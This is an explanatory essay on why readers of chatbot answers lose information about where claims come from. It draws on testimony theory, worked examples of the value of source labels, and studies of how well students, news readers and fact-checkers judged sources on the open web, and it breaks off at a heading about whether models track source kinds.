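Some evidence also suggests that people believe first and check later, though it is weaker than it once seemed. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. But they had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and when Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Readers idly curious about whales may therefore check less than readers asking about a medicine.

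A reader can sometimes judge a claim by its content alone. The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that someone who presents a logical argument doesn't expect the audience to accept the conclusion on her authority, because the premises are supposed to establish it. If a chatbot gives a proof and the reader can follow it, she can ignore where the proof came from. The objection that a claim is true or false whoever makes it is sound in such cases. It applies less to historical events, such as what happened off the Falkland Islands in the nineteenth century, which readers can't discover by reasoning alone.

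Readers' vigilance may also affect what people write. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends the view in its title against Kourken Michaelian, who questioned how much hearers' vigilance contributes to honesty. If Sperber is right, hiding the origins of claims harms more than the individual reader, because writers whose names are not attached to their words have less reputation to lose by being wrong.

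### Doubt, interests and independence

The most obvious thing a reader learns from a claim's origin is whether there are reasons to doubt it, and those reasons can mislead. Lackey describes a woman, Persia, whose eye doctor wrongly tells her that her vision will be unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, correctly sees a badger in the car park, and tells her friend Fred. Lackey argues that Fred can learn about the badger from Persia even though she had good reason to doubt her eyes. But if Fred had known about the doctor's warning, he would have had the same reason for doubt and might have rejected a true report. Similarly, "according to a forum post" could make readers doubt an accurate explanation that was posted by a whale biologist. Knowing where claims come from helps on average if those with doubtful origins are false often enough.

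The speaker's interests matter even when the speaker knows the subject well. Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, imagine someone who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" into a search engine. The matching pages come from state and local governments, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A predatory firm may know eviction law better than a small charity does, but it wants to exploit the tenant, and she can't tell that from a bare recommendation to call its number.

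Knowing where reports came from also helps a reader tell whether they are independent or copies of one another. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone reports on it, and that each source reports correctly 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. After one report in its favour, the claim is 70% likely to be true. A second report from a source that reached its view independently raises the odds from 7:3 to 49:9, or about 84%, and a third raises the probability to about 93%. But if the later sources copied the first, the probability stays at 70%, however many there are. The newspapers that reprinted the item about James Bartley and the whale therefore added no evidence to the original.

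A chatbot that has learned from a dozen reprints might accurately write that "newspapers of the time reported" Bartley's survival, and its user might assume that a dozen reporters had covered the story independently. Asking a second chatbot won't necessarily help, since it may have learned from the same pages. Charles Sturt University's *Generative AI could usher in an age of public ignorance* (2025) describes a change from exploring and triangulating between sources to accepting a single answer. This is a bit generous to browsing, because ten web pages can all come from one press release. Still, someone who sees the same sentences on three sites at least has a chance to suspect copying.

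### What a source label is worth

An invented example shows how much it can matter to know the kind of source. Suppose that a chatbot takes half its claims from an encyclopedia, 30% from a forum and 20% from fiction, and repeats them all without attributing phrases. Taken as statements about the real world, 95% of the encyclopedia claims are true, as are 70% of the forum claims and 50% of those from fiction. A claim from this chatbot is then true with probability

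0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.785.

Suppose a reader can act on a claim or ignore it. Acting on a true claim gains 1, acting on a false one loses 3, and ignoring it gains nothing. If the claim is true with probability *p*, acting gains *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

One reader sees only the claims. Since 78.5% is above 75%, she acts on all of them and averages 0.14 per question. A second reader also sees a *source label*, a short note beside each claim that names the kind of source it came from.

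| Kind of source | Share of claims | True | Average result of acting | What the second reader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 50% | 95% | +0.80 | Acts |
| Forum | 30% | 70% | −0.20 | Leaves it alone |
| Fiction | 20% | 50% | −1.00 | Leaves it alone |

The second reader acts on half the claims and averages 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 per question, so the labels add 0.26. Over a thousand questions, she avoids acting on 190 falsehoods but also passes up 310 truths, some of which may have come from whale biologists. She still comes out ahead because acting on a falsehood loses three times as much as acting on a truth gains.

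With other stakes the result can be quite different.

| Loss from a falsehood | Acting pays above | Average without labels | Average with labels | Worth of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.355 | 0.455 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Labels are useful when mistakes do moderate harm. If mistakes do little harm, both readers might as well act on everything, and if the harm is severe, even the encyclopedia isn't reliable enough and both should look for a better source. At a loss of 5, for example, the first reader can't safely use the chatbot at all, while the second can still use half of what it produces.

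The example favours labels because it assumes that they are correct, that the reader knows how reliable each kind of source is, and that she can't guess the kind of source from the claim. In practice she would recognise plenty of fiction without labels, so they would add less.

### If a chatbot is as good as a good doctor

The most serious objection to the idea that readers need to know where claims come from is that a sufficiently reliable chatbot would presumably evaluate sources for them, as a good doctor does for patients. Patients don't usually ask which textbook a diagnosis came from. They rely on the doctor to have read the textbooks, discarded the bad ones and combined the rest. If a chatbot did the same with encyclopedias and forums, its users wouldn't need source labels either. This objection becomes more serious as models improve.

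The objection is correct under a condition that can be stated exactly. Let *T* mean that the claim is true, let *A* stand for what the assistant communicates (the assertion itself, with any confidence it states), and let *K* be the kind of source. The condition is that, for every kind *k*,

P(*T* | *A*, *K* = *k*) = P(*T* | *A*).

Once a reader knows what the assistant asserted and how confidently, learning the kind of source may not change the probability that the claim is true. In that case, a source label can't change her best decision, so it doesn't improve her results on average.

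The original example fails the condition because the probability is 78.5% given the assertion alone but 70% once the reader learns that the claim came from the forum. Two easy changes would each fix this and make the label useless. The assistant could check every claim and assert only those that pass, so that its assertions are true 95% of the time whatever the kind of source. Readers with and without labels would then act every time and average 0.80. Alternatively, the assistant could keep the original claims but correctly state its confidence in each as 95%, 70% or 50%. Both readers would then act only on the 95% claims and average 0.40.

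A chatbot can be highly accurate overall and still fail the condition. Suppose a much better chatbot's claims are true 99% of the time when they come from the encyclopedia, 95% when they come from the forum and 85% when they come from fiction. With the same shares as before, it is right 95% of the time. If acting on a falsehood loses 9, acting is worthwhile only when a claim is more than 90% likely to be true. A reader without labels therefore acts on everything and averages 0.50, while a reader with labels skips the fiction and averages 0.60. At the original stakes, the threshold is 75% and all three kinds of claim exceed it, so the labels make no difference even though the condition still fails.

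A researcher could test whether real chatbots meet the condition by collecting many answers, grouping them by how confidently the chatbot stated them, and comparing within each group how often claims from different kinds of source are true. Equal rates would support the doctor comparison. Chatbots do sometimes fail, as when Google passed on a forum joke as cooking advice. The result probably also depends on the subject. The kind of source very likely makes no difference for the boiling point of water or a theorem the model can check for itself, but for a local custom or somebody's experience of a rare illness, there may be nothing to check a forum post against. Many chatbot answers also don't indicate how confident the chatbot is in individual sentences, which leaves readers with only the bare assertion to judge by.

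The reader may also know something that the assistant doesn't. Shah and Bender imagine an American who asks for the number of a 24-hour advice nurse, unaware that the right number depends on her hospital or insurer. Many web pages tell "you" to call at any hour. Search results would show which organisation each number belongs to, and she might notice that none of them is hers. A current chatbot might well ask who her insurer is. If it doesn't, it can give a number that is correct for most people who ask but wrong for her, and she would need to see the organisation's name to notice the error.

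Another weakness of the comparison with doctors is that a patient who takes a doctor's word knows its source, a particular doctor who has medical training and could lose their licence.

### Understanding and disagreement

Much of the debate about chatbots as search tools is about what readers lose even if the answers are right. *Rethinking Search* (Metzler, Tay and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four Google researchers, made an early case for direct answers. Metzler and colleagues argued that people with a question would like to consult an expert, but a search engine gives them a ranked list to read through. They called the language models of the time dilettantes rather than experts, because the models had learned many statements but couldn't point to documents that supported them. They proposed a model that would learn how words relate to particular documents as well as to other words, so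 that it could produce references along with its prose.

Metzler and colleagues give the example of a question about the health benefits and risks of red wine. A search engine returns documents with snippets, while a plain language model writes a fluent answer with no indication of how authoritative it is. They wanted a system that would write a fluent answer, cite its sources, and make clear whether each source was the primary one and, if not, what the primary one was. Their influential argument for direct answers therefore still treated the origin of a claim as useful information.

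*Musings About the Future of Search* (2024) goes further in defence of conversation. It argues that writing was a workaround for the shortage of experts' time, so reading was always a substitute for talking to someone who knew. Readers can't ask a page follow-up questions, and it often deals with a slightly different problem from theirs. This is a good argument for conversation, but it doesn't count against naming sources, because someone talking to an expert can ask how she knows.

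Shah and Bender wrote *Situating Search* largely in reply to Metzler and colleagues. Their technical argument was that language models only manipulate the forms of words and can't reason, which progress since 2022 has made much harder to defend. Their other argument concerns what people do when they search. Someone who asks for help with an eviction may not yet know what sort of help exists. By looking through the results, she learns that there are government offices, charities and firms, and which of them she would rather deal with. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that theories of information seeking differ widely but all treat it as purposeful activity. One of them, Marcia Bates's "berrypicking" model, describes search as a process that keeps changing.

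Metzler and colleagues proposed that answers on controversial topics should cover both sides fairly. Shah and Bender reply that readers also need to know how widely held each view is and what kinds of documents support it. An answer that lists one position from medical journals and another from a supplement seller's blog looks balanced if it doesn't identify the sources.

In a later essay, *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), Bender argues that chatbots would be a bad way to get information even if they were reliably right. A person searching the web with a medical question might find links to a university medical centre, WebMD, Dr. Oz and a patients' forum. Over time she would learn what each is good for. The forum might put her in touch with people who have the same illness, which is valuable even if she has to verify everything they say. A chatbot's answer gives her none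 of this. Bender adds that a system right 95% of the time is arguably more dangerous than one right half the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch the remaining 5%.

The remark about 95% is doubtful as a general rule. With the payoffs in the example, a reader who acts on every answer gains an average of 0.80 per question from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time and loses an average of 1.00 with one that is right half the time. Bender could fairly reply that nobody would act on everything the less accurate chatbot said, but then people would gain nothing from it either. The point about learning is better. Its weight depends on whether readers want to learn, which someone looking up the height of Everest for a crossword doesn't, and on whether lists of links taught people much about sources, which the essay doesn't measure. The point also supports a less drastic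 change than giving up chatbots. An answer that attributes one piece of advice to the medical centre and another to the forum would preserve some of the information about where the advice came from, if the reader paid attention to it.

The phrase "sealed knowledge" comes from Lindemann's *Chatbots, search engines, and the sealing of knowledges* (2024). *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) summarises the idea as a criticism of systems that condense a query into a single authoritative response, which takes information out of its context and narrows what users see. Bruns's *Understanding the Relationality of LLMs in Online Search* (2025) reports a talk in which Lindemann argued that knowledge belongs to people with bodies, in particular situations, and that information is knowledge someone has broken down so that others can receive it. On this view, language models separate knowledge from those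 people altogether.

Separating claims from their sources is partly an old ambition. Sundin recalls that Paul Otlet, a pioneer of documentation in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, wanted trained staff to extract facts from books and put them on cards, free of their authors' subjectivity. Any encyclopedia does something similar. The source also matters more for some claims than for others. A reader loses little by not knowing which laboratory measured a melting point, but may find advice on living with a disability hard to interpret without knowing who gave it and how they live.

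Readers can easily miss disagreement between sources even when an assistant states its confidence correctly. The Stanford encyclopedia describes two detectives investigating a theft from a restaurant. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph alone did it, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth alone did it. Each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. The owner is confident because they agree, but if she heard their reasons she would wonder whether there were two thieves. An assistant that had read both case files might correctly put the chance of a single thief at 60%, but the owner couldn't tell from that figure whether the evidence was thin or strong but conflicting. The difference affects what she should do next, since she should wait for more evidence if it is thin and have the detectives compare their evidence if it conflicts.

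### Is a chatbot's answer testimony?

All the theories of testimony described above assume that somebody is speaking. Another version of the Stanford encyclopedia's entry describes the basic act of testimony as a speaker saying, telling or asserting something, and a speaker who asserts something represents it as true. It is unclear whether a chatbot does that. In slides for a 2024 talk, Bender considers whether various machines have communicative intent. Bender suggests that a calculator is best understood as expressing its builders' intent to provide accurate answers under a system of rules. The builders of ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, perhaps intended to produce engaging text on the topic, but that intent is too far removed from what the sentences mean. If the same holds for present chatbots, neither their developers nor anyone else asserts the sentences they produce.

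People may be able to learn from a chatbot even if it has no beliefs. Lackey describes a teacher, Stella, whose creationism prevents her from believing in human evolution but who teaches it accurately from textbooks. Her pupils seem to learn from her that humans evolved. Some philosophers who think testimony can only pass on knowledge reply that the first speaker in the chain is the one who matters, and that the biologists behind the textbooks did know. Lackey and others dispute this reply. But if it is right, whether a reader can gain knowledge from a chatbot's sentence depends on its provenance, because the sentence must lead back to somebody who knew. A sentence copied from a biologist would meet that condition, but one that merges two sources into a claim neither of them made may not.

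If a chatbot's output isn't testimony, default trust doesn't obviously extend to it, because Burge's principle covers what someone presents as true. Readers would have to treat the chatbot as an instrument, like a thermometer, and trust it because of its record. Even people who side with Burge against Fricker about human speakers would then want positive reasons to trust it. Users have such reasons because they have seen chatbots give many correct answers, which is a large advantage over the aliens' notebook. But Fricker's point about categories applies to instruments too, so a good record on chemistry is weak evidence of reliability on folklore. Schneider, in *Chatbot Epistemology*, compares the epistemological problem chatbots present to a frog in slowly heated water, which never notices that it should jump out. Similarly, a user who came to trust a chatbot on chemistry may start trusting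 it on folklore without deciding to.

Other philosophers, including Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman, hold that telling someone something means giving an assurance that it is true, so the listener can complain to the speaker if it turns out to be false. A chatbot probably can't give such an assurance. Bender similarly answers the common reply that people can be wrong too by saying that people are accountable for what they say. But it doesn't follow that a chatbot's reader has less reason to believe what she reads. Lackey imagines an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who overhears one friend tell another that the ice cream shop is open. Nobody assured Evelyn of anything, but she has the same evidence as the friend and as much reason to go to the shop.

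Evelyn has no one to complain to if it is closed. Readers of a chatbot's answer are often in the same position, unless the answer includes a phrase attributing the claim to its source.

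## How well readers judged sources on the open web

Signs of genre and provenance help only readers who notice them and interpret them correctly. If most people ignored these signs when browsing, losing them to chatbots has had little effect on what they believe. Before chatbots became common, researchers asked people what kind of document was on their screen, where they had read a news story, and whether an unfamiliar website deserved trust. Most people did badly, though a few did very well.

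### Naming the kind of document

Librarians at the University of Florida noticed that students who asked how to cite a book often had a journal article in front of them. For *Identifying E-Resources*, two of these librarians, Buhler and Cataldo (2016), showed 765 students pictures of web pages and asked, "What would you call this?" The students could answer article, e-book, e-journal or website, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Most recognised a newspaper article (80%) and a book in Google Books (77%), but only 54% recognised an online encyclopedia as a book, and only 35% recognised a book on the site of the academic publisher Springer. At the time, Springer's site laid out books and journals almost identically, with a tiny picture of the cover, whereas a large cover dominated the Google page.

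Many of the students who misidentified the Springer book called it a website, which isn't exactly false. Buhler and Cataldo counted that answer as a mistake because citing a journal article as a web page leaves out the journal's title, which makes the article harder for readers to find.

Buhler and Cataldo later joined a larger project with Rutgers University and OCLC, a library organisation. The term *container collapse* comes from that project. *What's Format Got to do with It* (Faniel, Brannon and colleagues, 2021), a webinar about the project, shows a newspaper article and a blog post on the same site that look almost the same apart from an advertisement and the word "blog" in one address. Professionals get confused too. Cataldo's own library catalogue listed a standard medical textbook as both an e-book and a journal.

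The project's main experiment involved 175 students, from fourth grade (about nine years old) to graduate school. Each student began a pretend research assignment on Burmese pythons, an invasive snake in the Florida Everglades. After watching a news clip, the student typed a query into an imitation of Google that returned results the researchers had chosen in advance. The student picked the helpful results, decided which of those to cite, and rated their credibility from 1 to 5. Finally, the student sorted some of the results into eight containers: blog, book, conference proceeding, journal, magazine, news, preprint and website. Students thought aloud throughout, so the researchers could record which features of the results they paid attention to.

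None of the 175 students sorted everything correctly, and about 46% of them got between 50% and 60% right. One of the hardest items was an article from the magazine *Science News*, which students saw through JSTOR, an online library known mostly for academic journals. In the webinar's slides, Kear, Cataldo and colleagues (2021) report that 47 of the 116 students who sorted this article called it a journal, 31 called it news, and 15 (13%) correctly chose magazine, about what guessing among eight options would produce. Only three of the 30 graduate students got it right.

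Two-thirds of the elementary school pupils and all of the graduate students said it was important to know a source's container. Brittany Brannon, one of the researchers, suspects that students learn over the years that using journals gets them good grades, without learning what journals are for.

The sorting scores are a rough guide to what matters for belief, and they can be too high or too low. *Authority, Context and Containers* (Connaway, Valenza and colleagues, 2019) reports that 81% of the students labelled a Wikipedia article "website", which counted as correct. The list had no option for an encyclopedia, so a student could get this right without knowing what an encyclopedia entry is. Students of all ages struggled to identify a blog post by Captain Mitch, who runs airboat tours in the Everglades. One of the younger pupils couldn't settle on a label but reasoned that Captain Mitch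 was advertising his tours, so the page was unlikely to be news. An older student first rated the page's credibility two because of its odd name, then raised it to three because somebody who runs airboat tours probably knows about the local snakes. Both had worked out something about who was speaking and why, but the sorting task gave them no credit for it.

### Which signs helped

*Backgrounds and behaviors* (Cyr, Cataldo and colleagues, 2021) compared students' sorting scores with the features they had paid attention to. Students identified more containers if they paid attention to genre or to the organisation that hosted or published a page, and fewer if they concentrated on what the page was about. Attention to visual appearance, the web address or the snippet of text that Google shows under a link made no measurable difference. Students who opened more of the results tended to score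 better.

These are correlations, and the one for genre is partly circular, because a student who says aloud "this is a chapter" has nearly worked out that it comes from a book. The students who mentioned genre may have been the ones who already understood publishing. If so, telling the others to look for genre wouldn't help them much.

Students who relied on visual appearance gained nothing from it, at least in this task. This result is more informative because layout is one of the cues a chatbot removes most completely. The publisher's name was more useful, but it could also mislead. Many students assumed that everything on JSTOR was a journal article and that Wiley published only textbooks.

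Students who can't name a container may still respond to it. In *Container Collapse and the Information Remix*, Buhler, Faniel and colleagues (2019) looked at how 116 of the students judged three accounts of the same research on pythons and marsh rabbits. Those who found the original journal article helpful rated its credibility 4.59 out of 5 on average. A short unsigned item about the article in *Nature* got 4.19, and a report in *Time* got 3.68. A panel of teachers and librarians ranked the three in the same order, with scores of 5, 4.67 and 3.67.

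This is the best evidence from the project that ordinary readers use signs of a text's source. But the three texts also differed in length, detail and position in the search results, and each student rated only the ones they had already picked as helpful, so this wasn't a clean experiment. In *Genre Containers*, Brannon, Buhler and colleagues use the same data to suggest that genre may matter more when students judge helpfulness, and the container more when they judge credibility. They present this as an illustration, and three texts are too few to establish it.

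Some signs fail because readers don't know what they mean. A preprint is a research paper posted before other scientists have reviewed it. *Students’ Perceptions of Preprints Discovered in Google* reports that most of the 116 students didn't recognise the preprints among their results. Telling readers that a paper is a preprint may not be enough. The University of Georgia describes an experiment in which some people read a science news story that used the word "preprint" and mentioned that the research hadn't been peer reviewed. They rated the findings as just as certain as other readers did. When the researchers asked participants what "preprint" meant, 75% gave answers that showed they didn't really understand it. But participants did become less certain when the story said that the findings were tentative.

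### Remembering where a story came from

A reader may use a publisher's name while reading and forget it afterwards. *‘I Saw the News on Facebook’* (Kalogeropoulos and Newman, 2017) measured whether readers remembered it. The polling company YouGov tracked the computers of a panel of British internet users, with their permission, for four weeks in 2017. When someone spent at least five seconds on a story from one of about twenty major news sites, YouGov sent them a survey that gave the headline and asked which site they had read it on. They answered 10 to 48 hours after reading. The study covered 3,128 surveys from 1,609 people.

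Readers who had come from another page of the same site named the site correctly 81% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had come from Facebook or Twitter and 37% for those who had come from a search engine. Most of those who didn't name the site correctly said they couldn't remember it. People were better at remembering how they had reached the site, since 67% of those who had come through social media knew that they had.

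Kalogeropoulos and Newman found that familiarity explained much of the difference. People who go straight to a news site are usually its regular readers, who recognise it wherever they see it. The last column below is an estimate from the published percentages and the number of surveys in each group.

| How the reader reached the story | All readers | The site was their main news source | Other readers (estimate) |
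|---|---|---|---|
| From the same site | 81% | 92% | 63% |
| From a search engine | 37% | 72% | 32% |
| From social media | 47% | 80% | 38% |

Among loyal readers, those who came to a site directly were still 20 points more likely to name it than those who came from search, although Kalogeropoulos and Newman say that the differences between routes almost disappear in this group. About 62% of direct visits were to the reader's main news source, against 13% of visits from search. If the search group had had the same share of loyal readers as the direct group, it would have named the site about 57% of the time. Familiarity therefore accounts for a little under half of the overall 44-point gap. Some of the rest may arise because direct readers had seen at least two pages of the site, which gave them more chances to notice its name.

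The study included only people who clicked through to a story on a desktop or laptop computer. Those who only saw a headline in a feed probably remembered the outlet less often. But a low score a day later doesn't show that the outlet's name had no effect at the time. Someone might disbelieve a story because it was in the *Sun* and forget by the next evening which paper it was.

Psychologists call the process of working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. In a 1993 review with that title, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argued that people usually infer a memory's source rather than recalling it directly. They infer it from what else they remember, such as how something looked or sounded, where they were, and what they were thinking. For example, a reader who remembers a fact alongside a red banner and a large photograph can infer that it probably came from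 a tabloid.

On this theory, layout could help people remember where they read something, even though it didn't help the students sort documents, because web pages that look different leave different memory traces. A chatbot's answers about medicine, folklore and football all look the same, so someone trying to recall the source of a claim a week later would have little to go on except that it came from the chatbot. A survey like YouGov's could easily test this prediction.

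### Learning false facts from stories

People can also absorb false information when they know they are reading fiction. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which people read short stories and then took a general knowledge test. The stories made claims about the real world in passing, some true and some false. Readers used both kinds to answer the test questions, and did so more after reading the stories twice. They were aware of drawing on the stories, but reading the stories also made them more likely to believe they had already known the answers, even wrong answers that people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

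*Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) reports that people picked up errors from stories just as often when they had answered the same question correctly on an earlier test, and that this happened even for answers they had given with the highest confidence.

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students relied on the stories just as much after being warned that fiction can contain errors. Simplifying the stories to a sixth-grade reading level, which should have left readers more attention to spare, didn't help either. Readers were less misled when they had to press a key each time they spotted an error, but they were still misled to some extent.

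These experiments cast doubt on the idea that marking a text as fiction keeps readers from absorbing its errors, because the readers knew they were reading stories. Stacie Friend's explanation, that readers assume novelists get the background right, fits the results well. That assumption is usually sensible, since novelists seldom change facts such as the location of a capital city, but the experimenters planted errors at a higher rate than readers normally meet. The errors were also incidental to the plots, and nothing in the results suggests that readers came to believe in the characters. Yet a chatbot would mislead people most by repeating a story's main claim, such as a sailor's victory over a whale, as fact.

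### Reading like a fact-checker

Professional fact-checkers judged websites better than historians or students did, and they did it by spending very little time on the page. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task was to compare articles on the sites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller group that had broken away from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites looked professional. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, while most of the students preferred the College.

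The historians and students mostly read *vertically*. They stayed on the site, studied its text, and drew conclusions from its logo, address and references. Historians evaluate documents for a living, but many were no better at judging sites than the students. The fact-checkers looked at the site briefly, then opened new browser tabs and searched for what others had written about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew, quoted by Connaway and colleagues, wrote that fact-checkers "learned most about a site by leaving it". They named this approach *lateral reading*.

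The skilled readers therefore ignored most of the signs too. They needed little more than the organisation's name, because the people whose reliability was in question controlled everything on the page. An organisation can imitate a polished layout more easily than it can build a good reputation on other people's websites, which takes years.

Schools can teach lateral reading. In a field study published in 2022, Wineburg and his colleagues trained teachers in an urban school district to give six 50-minute lessons on the method in a compulsory high school government course. The 271 students who took the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes could have contributed. The tests also measured how well students evaluated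 a site when asked to, and students may not bother to do so otherwise.

There is much less evidence that ordinary library teaching helps. In Buhler and Cataldo's survey, 32% of students with no library instruction recognised the Springer book, against 39% of those who had received at least three kinds of instruction. For the encyclopedia, the students with no instruction did better, at 60% against 48%. The survey compared students who happened to have had different amounts of teaching, and it tested whether they could name a document, which lateral readers rarely need to do.

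### When searching backfires

People who are told to look something up are often not told what to search for. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether recent news articles were true. The researchers encouraged or instructed some participants to search online first. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as the correct answer.

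In the first experiment, people encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely than those who weren't to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had been wrong corrected themselves. The third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checks had had time to appear, and the effect was about as large.

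Searching also tended to raise belief in true articles. The important measure for a reader is *discernment*, the difference between how credible she finds true statements and how credible she finds false ones. The last column shows the difference between the two effects.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles rated true | True articles rated true | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
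| 1 | Searchers and non-searchers | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 |
| 2 | Same people before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3 | Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4 | Before and after, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5 | Searchers and non-searchers, Google required | +10.7 | +15.0 | +4.3 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the underlying figures, and the increases for true articles in the second and fourth experiments could be due to chance. Discernment rose slightly where the researchers compared separate groups and fell where the same people judged twice. Searching seems to have made people more inclined to believe whatever they were checking, without making them much better or worse at telling true from false.

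The fifth experiment suggests why. Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's Google results, then checked the sites against reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This pattern is consistent with the unreliable sites causing the increase, but it doesn't prove that they did, because people weren't assigned their results at random.

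The wording of a search strongly affected the results. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or address. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches that mentioned famine without the word "engineered" did. Researchers use the term *data void* for a topic or phrase on which a search engine has little reliable material to offer. Readers who search for such a phrase find other sites repeating the story and can easily mistake them for independent confirmation.

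Searching doesn't always backfire. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that 104 people who watched misleading videos about the pandemic rated them less credible after looking for information online, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. These viewers were sceptical to begin with, and better pages may have been available because so many health authorities had written about the subject.

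These findings are compatible because the participants in Aslett and colleagues' experiments were checking a story, whereas Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers were investigating a publisher. Filling the search results for an organisation's name with flattering pages is harder than filling those for a phrase that nobody else uses. Together, the findings suggest that the publisher's name is the most useful information on the page.

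### Checking an answer that has no publisher

Lateral reading begins with asking who is behind a page. When a chatbot answers without citations, the obvious reply is the company that made it. Looking up that company reveals almost nothing about whether a particular sentence is true, because the same company is behind the chatbot's answers about the boiling point of water and about the story that a sperm whale swallowed James Bartley.

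If a chatbot's answer has a citation, a reader can follow it and look up the publisher of the page, as they would when browsing. If the answer only names its source, as in "According to the American College of Pediatricians", a fact-checker can start by looking up that person or organisation, even without a link.

Without either, the reader has to search for the claim, which is riskier. Names, dates and places make the search safer. Someone who searches for "James Bartley whale" will quickly find that people have doubted the story for more than a century, but there is no comparable search for "sailors have occasionally survived inside whales". A chatbot can also help by accident when it rewrites a loaded phrase. If it turns "engineered famine" into "food shortages", the user has a neutral phrase to search for and will probably get better results, but she never sees the odd phrase that might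 have made her suspicious.

Fact-checkers look down the list of search results to see which organisations have written about the subject before choosing one, rather than automatically clicking on the first. A reader checking a chatbot's claim can do the same, provided she uses a list of results and not another generated summary.

She can also ask a chatbot to do the lateral reading. A model that can search the web will report who runs the American College of Pediatricians and what others have said about it, and may do so better than most of the historians Wineburg and McGrew studied. This works when she has a name to ask about, but asking a chatbot whether its own unattributed claim is reliable is more like judging a website without leaving it.

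### Was there much to lose?

A sceptic could take these findings as proof that readers have lost very little by using chatbots, because they weren't using the signs of a source's genre and origin anyway. Students couldn't tell a magazine from a journal, most people who came through a search engine forgot which paper they had read, and historians were misled by a good logo.

The objection is stronger than it first appears, because signs that readers misinterpret can be worse than none. Take again the invented chatbot that draws on an encyclopedia, a forum and fiction. At the original stakes, a reader who acts on everything averages 0.14 per question, and one who acts only on the encyclopedia's claims averages 0.40. Now suppose that she can see signs of the source but sorts claims into "encyclopedia" and "other" correctly only a proportion *q* of the time, whichever kind they are. Her average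 becomes

0.40*q* − 0.26(1 − *q*) = 0.66*q* − 0.26.

This exceeds 0.14 only if *q* is above about 61%, so the signs help a reader only if she is reasonably good at recognising sources. At 80% she averages 0.27, and at 55% she would do better to ignore the signs. The scores of 50% to 60% in the python experiment aren't directly comparable, because those students had eight options and many of their mistakes were harmless. For example, mistaking a *Science News* article for a journal article wouldn't mislead a student much about snakes.

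Averages, however, hide the readers who judged sources well. The fact-checkers needed only a name to reach the right answer faster than everyone else. Their skill also helps less careful readers. Someone who recognises a dubious source may write a correction, reply in the thread, or remove the claim from Wikipedia, which improves the page for thousands of others. Dan Sperber argues that vigilant hearers keep speakers honest, and this doesn't require every hearer to be vigilant. If a chatbot hides the source from everyone, the few who would have caught a mistake are no more able to catch it than the rest.

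How often readers use a cue is also a poor measure of its value, because they may need it only occasionally. The undergraduates in *Links as Evidence, Ads as Clues* said they checked sources more carefully when something important, such as their health or job, depended on the answer. Neither the python assignment nor the tracking study looked at people in that position. The python assignment was a pretend school project, and the tracking study counted any news story that had been open for five seconds.

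Students' reports of their own checking may be unreliable, though. Buhler and colleagues cite evidence that people who say they evaluate online sources more actually do so less. If readers don't check even when the stakes are high, the argument from availability is much weaker. Nobody seems to have tracked people's browsing at such times, for example in the week after a diagnosis.

Only some readers, then, used signs of kind and origin, and they used only some of those signs. Students and professionals both relied most on the publisher's name. Layout had the smallest effect, at least at the time of reading. A reader who never looked past the headline may even be better off with a chatbot, if it chooses its sources more carefully than she did. But the chatbot's answer no longer gives fact-checkers a name to look up, which leaves them worse off.

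## Whether models keep track of the kind of source they use

Readers who can't see where a chatbot's claims come from depend on the model to take the sources into account. Models often leave out claims that come from jokes or novels, as a good fact-checker would. But Google's search summaries were still repeating horror fiction as fact in June 2026, and experiments have found that a model can correctly call a source unreliable and then use it anyway.

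### Stories and jokes presented as fact

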